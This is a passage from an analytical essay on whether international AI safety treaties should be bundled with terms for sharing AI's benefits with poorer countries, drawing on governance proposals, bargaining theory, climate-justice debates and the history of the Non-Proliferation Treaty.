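Kenya could ask for that model in return for signing a safety treaty. Supporters of bundling, or negotiating safety duties and terms for sharing benefits as one package, expect many governments to want something similar. A treaty might require a state to pay for inspectors, turn away a profitable data centre or give up plans for its own AI industry. Every state gains from a lower risk of catastrophe, even if it stays outside the treaty, so each has a reason to let others make these sacrifices. Dennis and colleagues, in their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggest changing this incentive by making access to AI's benefits conditional on taking part.

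Suppose an AI safety treaty would cost Kenya $50 million a year, and the added safety is worth $200 million a year to Kenyans. If enough other countries would sign anyway, Kenya does best by staying out, because it gets the $200 million benefit without paying the $50 million. Now suppose members also receive a medical AI model worth $80 million a year to Kenya. Signing then brings Kenya $230 million a year (200 − 50 + 80), compared with $200 million if it stays out, so it signs. The offer works only if the model is worth more than the $50 million Kenya gives up and Kenya can't get it without signing.

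A promise to share might also discourage a race, as in the model of the windfall clause, but the effect depends on what the leader shares. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the leader's advantage and tempts a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes two deals that the United States might offer. It could share benefits with countries that join a coalition on safe AI development, or it could use benefits to protect its lead and then use the time gained for safety work. In the second deal, the United States might give rivals AI for defence if they halt their riskiest projects and don't steal American models. Taiwan might get money and more military protection for supplying chips and tightening its export controls. Kenya could be useful to the coalition but has little to offer in a deal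 to protect the American lead.

### Resources, access or money

Of GovAI's three ways of sharing benefits, providing development resources, such as computing power and training data, would do most for Kenya's independence, because Kenyans could adapt or build models themselves. Companies already offer some of these resources. Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, for example, announced an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. But each resource is of little use without the others, since a country needs engineers and reliable electricity to use chips.

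With access to finished models, Kenya avoids the cost of developing its own. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost the same $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20 per cent of average income in a low-income country. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, or governments could subsidise the price. Cheaper subscriptions would still not reach many people, because only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

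Money is the most flexible of the three, because Kenya could spend it on models, schools or roads. An international body might buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The dividends would tend to rise as the companies became more profitable, which is also when workers might need the most help.

These forms of sharing differ in who can enforce the bargain. An American company can switch off access, so the United States can punish Kenya for breaking a safety rule, but Kenya has no protection if the United States breaks its own promise. Chips in Nairobi protect Kenya better, but Kenya could keep them after leaving the treaty.

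### Chips and trade as rewards

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. The name recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted civilian nuclear technology alongside limits on its dangers. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards and keep dangerous models, and the chips needed to build them, from outsiders. The members that gained most from AI would have to share its benefits, especially with poorer members. O'Keefe sees this sharing as compensation for the burdens of the first two commitments.

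Poorer members could choose from subsidised access, help adapting models, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants them to help write these terms from the start. He expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions, so the coalition would have to be generous to compete.

A central organisation would set the standards, and each government would apply them at home. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software. The threat is believable because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

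The threat works much better against Kenya than against the United States. If Washington stopped paying for Kenya's access, Kenya could hardly expel it. Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold supplies, but they would risk their own security for Kenya's benefit. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain powerful members but doesn't specify a penalty for a donor that stops paying, and he lists funding among the unsolved problems.

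O'Keefe worries more that a recipient country might accept computers and model weights, then leave the coalition and keep them. He therefore wants benefits to be shared in ways that empower recipients without helping them defect. This conflicts with Kenya's interest in receiving things nobody can take back. One possible compromise is to hand over older or specialised models permanently and keep the most powerful ones under supervision.

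*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Belfield's related proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would apply the idea of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to the most advanced AI chips.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes using trade to reward countries that meet international AI standards. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI rules met its standards. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI in uncertified countries and stop selling AI chips to those countries. A country that broke the rules would lose its certificate and its access to those markets and chips.

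This scheme would give Kenya a strong reason to join, but mostly by threatening its existing trade. As AI spreads through the economy, the import ban could cover much of what Kenya exports. Kenya might have to pay for new regulators just to keep selling its goods, so certification could get it to join without giving it a larger share of AI's benefits.

### A convention and a shared laboratory

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. The convention would contain principles and procedures, and states would take on detailed duties in separate agreements called protocols.

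The safety protocol would come first. It would leave low-risk AI alone and require licences for riskier systems. Only an international laboratory could build very risky systems, and nobody could build extremely risky ones until adequate safeguards existed. A council would make the political decisions, an agency would monitor states, and another body would settle disputes. A core group of countries could start the protocol, but it should eventually cover every country.

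Protocols on access and benefit-sharing are listed only as possible later agreements, so the convention would join safety and distribution in principle but postpone the distributive terms. This delay fits poorly with Cass-Beggs and colleagues' own point that governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour promises of redistribution before the gains exist. States that share this worry could open both protocols for signature on the same day, or agree that neither takes effect without the other.

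Others have also proposed joint laboratories. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several plans by their limits on the computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Under Tolga Bilge's plan, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that only a Multinational AGI Consortium be allowed to train models above 10²⁴.

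Under such a plan, the United States and China would give up their most advanced national projects and share control of a joint one. Most other countries have no such project to give up, so the terms of membership matter more to them. GovAI compares pooled computing power to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share expensive equipment. A joint laboratory could give Kenyan scientists computing time, give Kenya a vote on releasing models, or do neither. Scholefield and colleagues leave global inequality out of their review because the proposals they discuss don't directly address it.

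A member might breach the agreement by secretly training its own model, in which case the other members could exclude it from future work. The country hosting the laboratory might also seize it. The other members might then have nothing left to exclude that country from, so they would want to keep copies of the models and some of the computers elsewhere.

### Agreements to limit or halt frontier AI

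In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model. NATO's members and China sign it, then press other states to join. In Finke's pessimistic scenario, no signatory can physically stop another from developing AI, so a state that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation.

That penalty weakens if the leverage argument is right. Finke notes that reputation is especially valuable while states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which may not last.

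Finke focuses on how the limits would end. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. He assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

Distributive terms would fit naturally into the conditions for relaxing the limits. For example, the signatories could agree not to raise the limits until an access fund was running. The frontier states would then have to pay before they could resume, while they still wanted something from the others. But this would help Kenya only if it had a say in the conditions. This requirement could also keep the limits in place after the danger had passed, or drive an impatient government to withdraw.

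In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it. They think the halt might have to last decades, and they list slower benefits from AI among its disadvantages. They treat benefit-sharing as one of the research questions about how states might reach an agreement. During a halt, rich countries could share existing models, but the very large profits that would trigger a windfall clause might never appear.

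| Proposal | What members give up | What they get | After a breach | Form of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Unsafe development and free trade in advanced chips | Models, computing power, training or cash | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | All three |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Weaker rules at home | Continued trade and chip supplies | Loss of both | Mainly resources |
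| Framework convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Very risky national projects | Lower risk now, benefits under later protocols | A disputes body decides | Left to later protocols |
| Joint laboratories | National projects above a limit | Part of a common project | Exclusion from the common project | Resources, perhaps access |
| Computing limit (Finke) | Training runs above the limit | Lower risk | Mainly loss of reputation | None required |

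### What sharing could cost

Sharing AI models or chips can increase the risks that a treaty is meant to reduce. A capable model might help a terrorist group design a biological weapon, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Shared chips might also help new developers compete, putting pressure on existing ones to test less and release sooner. GovAI suggests supervising access and monitoring shared cloud computing to limit these risks. Sharing money spreads dangerous capabilities less directly, though a government could spend it on chips.

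Frontier states could also use sharing to coerce weaker countries. The United States might restrict technology that would otherwise have reached Kenya through ordinary trade, then present lifting those restrictions as a benefit. Or it might supply Kenyan hospitals for five years, then threaten to stop unless Kenya voted with it at the UN. Both O'Keefe's coalition and the certification scheme depend on controlling who gets chips, so they are especially open to this abuse. Even conditions meant only to improve safety can limit a recipient's freedom, for instance if a chip reports how its owner uses it.

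Countries may not need the AI that a treaty offers if they can buy similar models cheaply. In early 2025, a software developer's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, equal to 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, but prices were falling quickly. Suppose the treaty's medical model would bring Kenya $80 million in annual benefits, and an ordinary model on the market would bring it $70 million of that. Signing would then add only $10 million, too little to cover the treaty's $50 million cost. Kenyans would benefit from cheap AI, but the treaty would have to offer a different reward for signing.

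Leading states' other aims may leave little to share. GovAI expects sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, which is probably also when access would matter most to everyone else. Governments do share with rivals when sharing protects both sides. The United States gives other countries, including China, data on objects in space to prevent satellite collisions. By the same logic, software that protects Kenyan hospitals from cyberattacks should be easier to obtain than a general model, because attacks can spread across borders.

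GovAI also worries that sharing may be too difficult to arrange. Several governments or companies would have to pay at once and agree whether to divide the benefits by country, population or need. GovAI recommends starting now with internet infrastructure and specialised applications in health or farming, which carry little risk and don't require a treaty.

### Whose consent an agreement needs

All this assumes that Kenya's signature is worth offering benefits for. O'Keefe relies on the countries that control the chip supply chain. Finke starts with NATO and China, while the draft superintelligence treaty starts with only the United States and China. In these plans, a small group makes the agreement effective and then offers terms to all other countries.

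The members of a safety agreement can pay an outside state to join or prevent it from doing harm, and they will normally choose the cheaper option. Suppose an agreement is worth 1,000 units to its members, and would lose 20 units of that value if Kenya stayed out and hosted developers fleeing the rules. The members would pay Kenya up to 20 units to join if they had no alternative. But if they could keep advanced chips out of Kenya for 3 units, they would pay it no more than 3.

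China is in a much stronger position than Kenya. If its refusal would destroy 900 of the 1,000 units and nobody could prevent it from building frontier AI, the other members would concede almost anything. China would probably demand power-sharing as well as money. A chip supplier such as the Netherlands can also ask for a lot, because the controls on Kenya and everybody else depend on its cooperation. The participation argument therefore strongly supports concessions to China and the suppliers, but gives Kenya only a modest claim.

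Kenya's claim could grow if training became cheaper. Scholefield and colleagues explain that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given model, so treaty limits would need regular revision. Export controls would work less well if developers could build dangerous models with older chips that are already widespread. In the example, the cost of controlling Kenya might rise from 3 units to 15, which would raise the most the members would pay for its cooperation.

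The choice of limit also affects how many governments a treaty needs. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which few developers can afford. Miotti and Wasil have also proposed a worldwide cap of 10²¹, 10,000 times lower. A treaty with that cap would restrict universities and small companies in many countries, so far more governments would have to cooperate.

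This is one of the few ways AI progress could increase poor countries' leverage. They shouldn't rely on it, because frontier states could respond with sanctions or sabotage instead of payment. Also, if Kenya joined only after the core members had written the rules, it could negotiate what it received for joining but not the design of the system. Including recipients from the beginning, as O'Keefe advises, would help them more than their leverage alone could.

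### What governments had agreed by December 2026

So far, AI safety and benefit-sharing have been paired mostly on meeting agendas. India organised its AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 around seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI and another on wider access to AI resources. GovAI had hoped that this series of summits, which began with a focus on safety, might become a forum for benefit-sharing. Wiaterek and Snoeij had hoped that India would use its huge market to demand better terms for poorer countries. The summit's commitments were voluntary, so no government's access to AI resources depended on its safety record.

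The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance also covers both safety and benefit-sharing. The General Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, with an agenda that included safe AI and the gap in capabilities between countries. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, not a treaty negotiation. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended using it to prepare a roadmap, with annexes that governments could negotiate and put into practice. Such annexes could tie a safety duty to a promise of access. Without something like them, countries can discuss how to distribute AI's benefits in the Dialogue but will still be postponing a settlement.

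The United States and China, the two frontier states, have limited their cooperation on AI to safety and security. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November the two countries agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither step gives third countries any money or access.

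The accord that Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September also does not address how AI's benefits should be distributed. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and includes no commitments by foreign governments, so the United States had no reason to offer them a share of the benefits in return for taking part.

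Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (December 2025) that AI governance lacked systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits, and none of these four processes has created one. Poor countries have also often been absent from the talks. GovAI cites a UN count of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN between 2019 and 2024. The G7 countries, with about 9 per cent of the world's people, took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

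## The objection that bundling delays safety agreements

Governments could invite those 118 countries to the safety talks and put access to AI on the agenda. Supporters of the survival-first view fear that the talks would drag on or collapse while developers built more dangerous systems. If they are right, premise 5 of the leverage argument is false, because obtaining early promises would reduce safety too much.

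### What an extra issue does to a negotiation

Suppose the United States wants to inspect Chinese data centres. It would gain 60 units of value from inspections and China would lose 20, so China refuses. China wants to buy advanced American chips. It would gain 50 units from the purchase and the United States would lose 25, so the United States refuses. If they negotiate over both together, the United States gains a net 35 units and China a net 30, so both can sign.

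Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain how linking issues can help both sides. They also observed that most well-known proposals to link issues seemed intended instead to extend a country's power in one area into others. For example, the United States might threaten Kenya's exports unless Kenya accepted inspections. Kenya might sign, but it would be worse off than if nobody had linked the two issues.

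Adding issues can also destroy a deal, as Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic*. Suppose the conference adds a term under which the two powers pay for computing centres in poor countries, at a cost of 40 units to the United States and 35 to China. Each would now lose 5 units by signing the package, so both refuse, and neither the inspections nor the centres go ahead. If the centres cost each power only 10 units, both would still gain from the package and sign it. The two powers can spend part of their gain from the trade over inspections and chips on other countries, but every new demand uses up some of that gain.

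New issues often bring new parties, and Sebenius finds that new parties can also create or destroy a deal. If each government has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying a treaty, and they decide independently, a treaty that needs two ratifications has a 90 per cent chance of taking effect, while one that needs 20 has a 36 per cent chance. Any government whose signature is essential can also hold out for a bigger payment. Drafters can avoid much of this by giving Kenya benefits under the treaty without a veto over it, though the United States and China could then rewrite those benefits without Kenya's consent.

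Linkage also takes more work. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that both of these early papers emphasised the extra cost of reaching an agreement. Officials who understand data-centre inspections might have to wait for colleagues who handle aid, trade and company law.

How much bundling delays a safety agreement depends a lot on how tightly the treaty ties safety to benefit-sharing. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, study "negotiation tie-in", a requirement that agreements cover several issues at once. Without it, countries in their model can sign separate agreements with different partners. Under a strict tie-in, a dispute over Kenya's share of the benefits could block inspections in China. If the safety rules can take effect alone, such a dispute does much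 less harm, but the frontier states can then get the rules without sharing the benefits.

### Why lasting stakes encourage governments to hold out

Even governments that all want an agreement may delay it by fighting over its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two phases, bargaining over which agreement to adopt and then enforcing it. Earlier theorists, who concentrated on enforcement, argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. Fearon accepted this, but showed that a long future can also make bargaining harder, because a state would benefit from better terms for longer.

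In his model, two states can choose between two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one gives in, and waiting costs them both something every year. If neither gives in at the start, the expected delay in years is

d / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d))

An agreement produces benefits worth 1 unit a year, which the two states share. Each state gets an extra d a year under the agreement it prefers. The states lose c₁ and c₂ respectively for each year without an agreement, and they discount future benefits at a rate r. In Fearon's example, the winner of the dispute gets the whole unit, each state loses 5 units a year without an agreement, and both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The average delay is then one year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of settling within that time.

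The first row of the table is Fearon's example, and the others are added calculations with his formula.

| Case | Gap between the two agreements (d) | Yearly cost of waiting, each state | Discount rate | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon's example | 1 | 5 | 10% | 1 year |
| Less to fight over | 0.1 | 5 | 10% | About 1 month |
| States care more about the future | 1 | 5 | 2% | 5 years |
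| Waiting costs less | 1 | 1 | 10% | 5 years |

A permanent division of AI's benefits could matter for centuries, so governments would have good reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon finds that states settle faster, on average, when the gains from cooperating are temporary. Negotiators could therefore reduce the delay by offering Kenya a few years of access to models instead of a permanent share of profits. But Kenya would then have to renew that access from a weaker position.

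Governments could also put safety rules into force at once and go on bargaining over benefits. This would protect everyone during the talks, but governments would have less to lose by waiting, and in the table that change lengthens the delay from one year to five. Once the frontier states had their inspections, they would have little reason to hurry the talks on benefits.

Delay doesn't hurt all governments equally. In another version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses by waiting, and the one that loses less holds out longer and is more likely to get its way. If losses range from 1 to 2 units a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, a state that loses 1.9 units a year gives in after about six months, while one that loses 1.2 is prepared to wait about 11 years. These losses stay fixed during the talks, but in an AI race the leader would probably lose less by waiting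 as it pulled ahead. A long negotiation could therefore leave China or the Netherlands with worse terms, as well as leaving everybody less safe, so countries that want a share have their own reason to keep the talks short.

Under Fearon's model, premises 4 and 5 of the leverage argument also conflict. If governments expect nobody to enforce an agreement, they don't bargain seriously over it, though they may sign something vague for political reasons. The clause about "the gap between countries" in the September call probably caused no delay, because it commits nobody to anything. A binding promise to give Kenya 2 per cent of AI profits would be worth much more, and governments would fight much harder over whether to make it 1 per cent or 3.

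Leaving fairness out can also weaken a treaty after governments sign it. Fearon finds that lopsided agreements between two equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. The United States and China might therefore sign an unfair safety treaty quickly but fail to sustain it. Weak states accept lopsided terms more readily because they would suffer more without an agreement. The need for enforcement is therefore a reason to offer China fair terms, but it gives the frontier states no similar reason to offer them to Kenya.

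The model's main weakness is that it allows only two possible agreements, while real negotiators can split the difference. In standard models where negotiators can compromise and know everything about each other, they settle immediately. When each side hides how little it would accept, long delays are possible but not certain. Fearon offers some supporting history, including trade talks in which governments made key concessions only just before a firm deadline, but he calls this a preliminary assessment. The political scientist Tingley, whose work follows Fearon's, notes that most laboratory experiments emphasise the opposite effect, that people cooperate better when they expect to meet again. Fearon's result is a good reason to expect bundling to cause some delay, but nobody can use it to predict how much.

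### How much safety a fairer division is worth

A simple calculation shows how much delay would be too much. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of these scholars proposed it. Let the value of the future be

S(1 − v(1 − g))

S is the chance that humanity survives, and g is the chance of a fair distribution if it does. The share of the future's value that depends on fairness is v, so at v = 0.1 an unfair future is worth 90 per cent as much as a fair one.

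Suppose that without bundling humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival and a 20 per cent chance of a fair distribution. Bundling raises the chance of a fair distribution to 50 per cent, but it also delays the safety agreement, which lowers the chance of survival to 86 per cent. The last column of the table shows how far the chance of survival could fall before bundling stopped being worthwhile.

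| Share of value that depends on fairness (v) | Value without bundling | Value with bundling | Lowest acceptable chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.828 | 0.817 | 87.2% |
| 0.14 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 85.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.684 | 0.731 | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.645 | 72.0% |

Bundling is worse than the alternative at v = 0.1, about equal at 0.14, and better at 0.3. So people who agree on every probability can still disagree about bundling. An American official who thinks an unfair future is nearly as good as a fair one should oppose bundling, while a Kenyan official who thinks an unfair future is worth half as much should support it.

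If every year without an agreement carries an extra 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, a delay of about four and a half years lowers the chance of survival by four percentage points. At 5 per cent a year, a delay of less than 11 months is enough. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon should therefore worry much more about long talks, even if they care a lot about fairness.

The benefit of bundling also depends on whether the stronger side would keep its promises. If bundling raised the chance of a fair distribution to only 30 per cent, because the leading state would probably break its word, the break-even value of v would rise from 0.14 to 0.34. Delaying a safety treaty for an unenforceable promise would not be worth it for most people.

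Bundling can raise the chance of survival if a safety treaty needs a state that will join only in return for distributive terms. Suppose China would refuse a treaty that dealt only with safety but would sign one that also guaranteed it access to chips. If its participation raised the chance of survival from 90 to 92 per cent, even after accounting for the delay, bundling would be better at every value of v, including for someone who cared only about survival.

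Bundling has to increase participation enough to make up for the delay it causes. If China's membership would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, bundling would have to make China 20 percentage points more likely to join to offset a four-point loss from delay. Kenya's membership might add a tenth of a point, so even making Kenya certain to join would offset very little of that loss. Kenya's terms would therefore have to cause much less delay or be justified by fairness.

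Negotiators can accept some distributive terms and reject others. Chip sales that bring China into a treaty could justify years of negotiation, while a dispute over the voting rules of a global benefits fund might not justify six months. But a package that satisfied China might contain nothing for Kenya. Weighing each term against the delay it causes also treats survival and fairness as separate, when an unfair treaty between rivals might collapse and make everyone less safe.

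### The same dispute in climate policy

Scholars have argued for decades about whether a climate treaty should deal with justice between rich and poor countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* distinguishes isolationists, who would treat the ethics of climate change separately from problems such as poverty and trade, from integrationists, who would treat them together. Some isolationists predict, as opponents of bundling in AI do, that countries with different theories of justice will deadlock if the issues are negotiated together.

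In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), Posner and Weisbach argue that the best and possibly only way to get an effective climate treaty is to leave out redistribution and compensation for historical wrongs. They think that insisting on both would doom the treaty and leave poor countries far worse off. In a passage quoted in a review of the book, they still support far more redistribution from rich people in rich countries to poor people in poor countries than anybody is seriously proposing, but not through a climate treaty.

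Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, defend the rule behind this advice, that a treaty must advance the interests of every state that joins. They acknowledge that this rules out nearly all the major proposals for a climate treaty. Under the rule, if a treaty stopped Kenya from hosting a data centre that was worth more to it than the added safety, the other members would have to compensate it. But powerful states could claim compensation too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Posner and Weisbach recognise that a powerful state might demand so much that others ended up with more than their fair share of the burden.

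The philosopher John Broome proposes "efficiency without sacrifice". In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024), he says experience has shown that governments won't invest enough in stopping climate change for moral reasons, so they need selfish ones. Suppose that cutting emissions would cost people today 40 units and save future people 100. Governments could borrow the 40 units and leave future taxpayers to repay them. People today would then lose nothing, and future people would still be 60 units better off, ignoring interest. Broome wants a World Climate Bank to arrange the borrowing.

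Broome's *Efficiency and future generations* explains why this is possible. Emitters harm other people without paying for it, which economists call an externality. With some unusual exceptions, an economy with an externality is wasteful, and people can eliminate the waste without leaving anyone worse off by their own judgment. Broome accepts that it is unjust to make future people pay to be spared the harm, but thinks a treaty on these terms is better than none. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has compared such arrangements to extortion, because the people causing the harm get paid to stop.

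On the other side, the philosopher Henry Shue argued in "The Unavoidability of Justice" (1992) that climate negotiators cannot avoid questions of fairness. He also described "compound injustice", in which one injustice leaves a country too weak to refuse the next. He pressed the point again before the Paris climate conference in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably* (2015), which says that people who dismiss fairness assume an outdated idea of sovereignty, under which a nation may ignore the vital interests of people far away or not yet born.

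The philosopher Simon Caney asks why climate change should have its own separate principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and other integrationists point out that climate change threatens the same interests as poverty, such as food, water and health. Anyone deciding who should pay for cutting emissions also relies on broader ideas, such as everyone's right to a decent standard of living. Climate policies also change who has land, energy and food.

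Both sides have a point about feasibility. *Climate Justice*, a review of Posner and Weisbach's book in the Michigan Law Review, agrees that overly aggressive ethical claims could derail a climate agreement, but finds that Posner and Weisbach marginalize justice too much. Falkner (2019), in *The unavoidability of justice – and order – in international climate politics*, traces the role of justice in climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris to show both the power and the limits of justice claims.

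### Which climate arguments apply to AI

Posner and Weisbach's advice to keep redistribution out of the treaty assumes that there is another way to achieve it. That assumption is fairly reasonable for climate change, because rich countries can raise their aid budgets after signing and will still need other countries. If the leverage argument is right, AI is different, because a supplier such as South Korea could lose its leverage before later talks on access began. Separating the issues would weaken the poorest countries' position less, because they have little leverage to lose, but it would leave them relying on others' generosity.

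Posner and Weisbach's rule that no state should lose by joining a treaty also gives less protection when AI could transform what every state would have without one. In Forethought's example, the loser of the AI race ends up with 1 unit out of 10,000. A treaty that gave it 2 units would satisfy the rule if negotiators compared the treaty with losing the race. The rule would protect states much better if negotiators used each state's position today as the baseline.

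Rich countries burned fossil fuels for generations before poor ones did, and much of the dispute in climate talks concerns who should pay for the emissions. This major obstacle hardly arises with AI, because frontier AI has a much shorter history and most benefit-sharing proposals concern future gains or compensation for what a country gives up. Governments could agree on such proposals without first settling blame for the past.

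However, poor countries were harder to leave out of a climate treaty. Large developing countries such as India produce substantial emissions, so rich countries have a practical reason to heed Shue's appeal to fairness. But a small group of governments could make a reasonably effective AI safety agreement without Kenya, at least while training a dangerous model remains expensive.

Negotiators still couldn't keep distribution out of a safety agreement, because many safety measures also affect who benefits from AI. A treaty that bans exports of advanced chips to countries outside the group limits both the danger from those countries and the growth of their industries. A rule that lets the United States keep its existing models but forbids anyone else to build similar ones divides AI's benefits, even if the text never mentions them. Caney's argument applies most strongly to AI here, because negotiators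 can postpone a benefits fund but can't decide who may have chips without also deciding who benefits.

Broome's idea could help poor countries get paid while they still have some leverage. A development bank could pay Kenya today by borrowing against the taxes that governments expect to collect from AI companies. The lenders would carry the risk that a powerful company or state refused to pay later, and they might be better able than Kenya to press for the money. But lenders would charge heavily for that risk, or refuse to take it.

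The economic argument behind Broome's proposal is also harder to apply to AI. Developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them, so AI safety involves an externality. But *Efficiency and future generations* deliberately sets uncertainty aside, and governments disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. An American president who thinks the danger is tiny would see a two-year pause as a large sacrifice, whatever economists calculated. Paying him to accept the pause could also encourage other governments to start dangerous projects in order to be paid to stop.

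A more modest way to include fairness would be to follow Shue, who argues that emissions for basic needs should take priority over emissions for luxuries. A safety treaty could similarly exempt low-risk AI for clinics, schools and farms from its limits on chips and models. Kenya could then use these systems without winning a share of anyone's profits, and the frontier states would have little to gain by opposing the exemption.

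## What past treaties show about bundling and postponement

Governments have bundled benefits with safety duties before. In talks on nuclear weapons, the oceans, the ozone layer and pandemics, countries with less technology asked for money, know-how or medicines in return for cooperating on a shared problem. Some received what they asked for within a few years, and others are still waiting.

### Nuclear weapons: promises without dates

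The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 aims to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. Five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them, while every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Many countries without the bomb thought this was a poor exchange. According to the European Leadership Network, they wanted stronger commitments to disarm and feared that the treaty would restrict their use of nuclear energy. Those that could have built a bomb had the most leverage, and they had it before they signed. The American and Soviet drafts would have made the treaty permanent, but America's European allies insisted on a limit of 25 years, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of the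 treaty's extension. West Germany and Italy worried that a permanent treaty might "forever divide the world into haves and have-nots", in the words of a history quoted by Nielsen and Simpson (2004). Kenya couldn't have built a bomb, but it benefited from the limit too, because every member would have a vote in 1995 on how long to extend the treaty.

The decision needed only a majority, and nearly all the members were non-nuclear states, so those states seemed to have a strong bargaining position. But *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) reports that most of them had concluded that their security depended on the treaty. A threat to let it lapse was hard to believe, because that would have hurt them as well as the nuclear powers. The nuclear powers also lobbied hard, and their opponents were divided. Nigeria wanted one short extension, while Indonesia and Iran wanted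 a series of renewable periods but agreed on 25 years for each only after the conference had begun. The Indonesian and Iranian proposal attracted 14 sponsors, against 111 for a Canadian proposal to make the treaty permanent.

The non-nuclear states could still deny the nuclear powers a unanimous result, and they used this leverage to get three other decisions. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes these as more thorough reviews every five years, a set of disarmament goals, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, estimates that up to a third of the members would not have accepted a permanent treaty without such decisions. According to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution*, Arab states say they agreed because of the Middle East resolution.

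The permanent extension was legally binding, but the goals and reviews were only politically binding. Rauf and Johnson point out that members would remain bound by the treaty even if the nuclear powers failed to meet the goals. The nuclear powers therefore got what they wanted at once, and the other members would have to press them later to keep their commitments.

Negotiators finished a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, on schedule, but it has never come into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Governments have not concluded the promised treaty on bomb material, and the Middle East has no weapons-free zone. In May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without agreement, three months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).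 Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran, so unkept promises to disarm weren't the only obstacle. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, but mostly because the Cold War ended and the two largest powers made their own agreements.

The promise of peaceful technology had a mixed record. Many members got reactors, medical equipment and training. But Article V also promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. By 1995 the members agreed that there had been none. A treaty that promised Kenya one particular AI system might likewise turn out to have promised something of no use.

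Members also agreed in 1995 that countries buying nuclear supplies should accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Kimball and Rydell note that many suppliers ignored this principle after the United States began expanding nuclear cooperation with India in 2005. India had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Countries that had given up the bomb to get nuclear technology could fairly object that India didn't have to.

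### The seabed: a detailed claim on future profits

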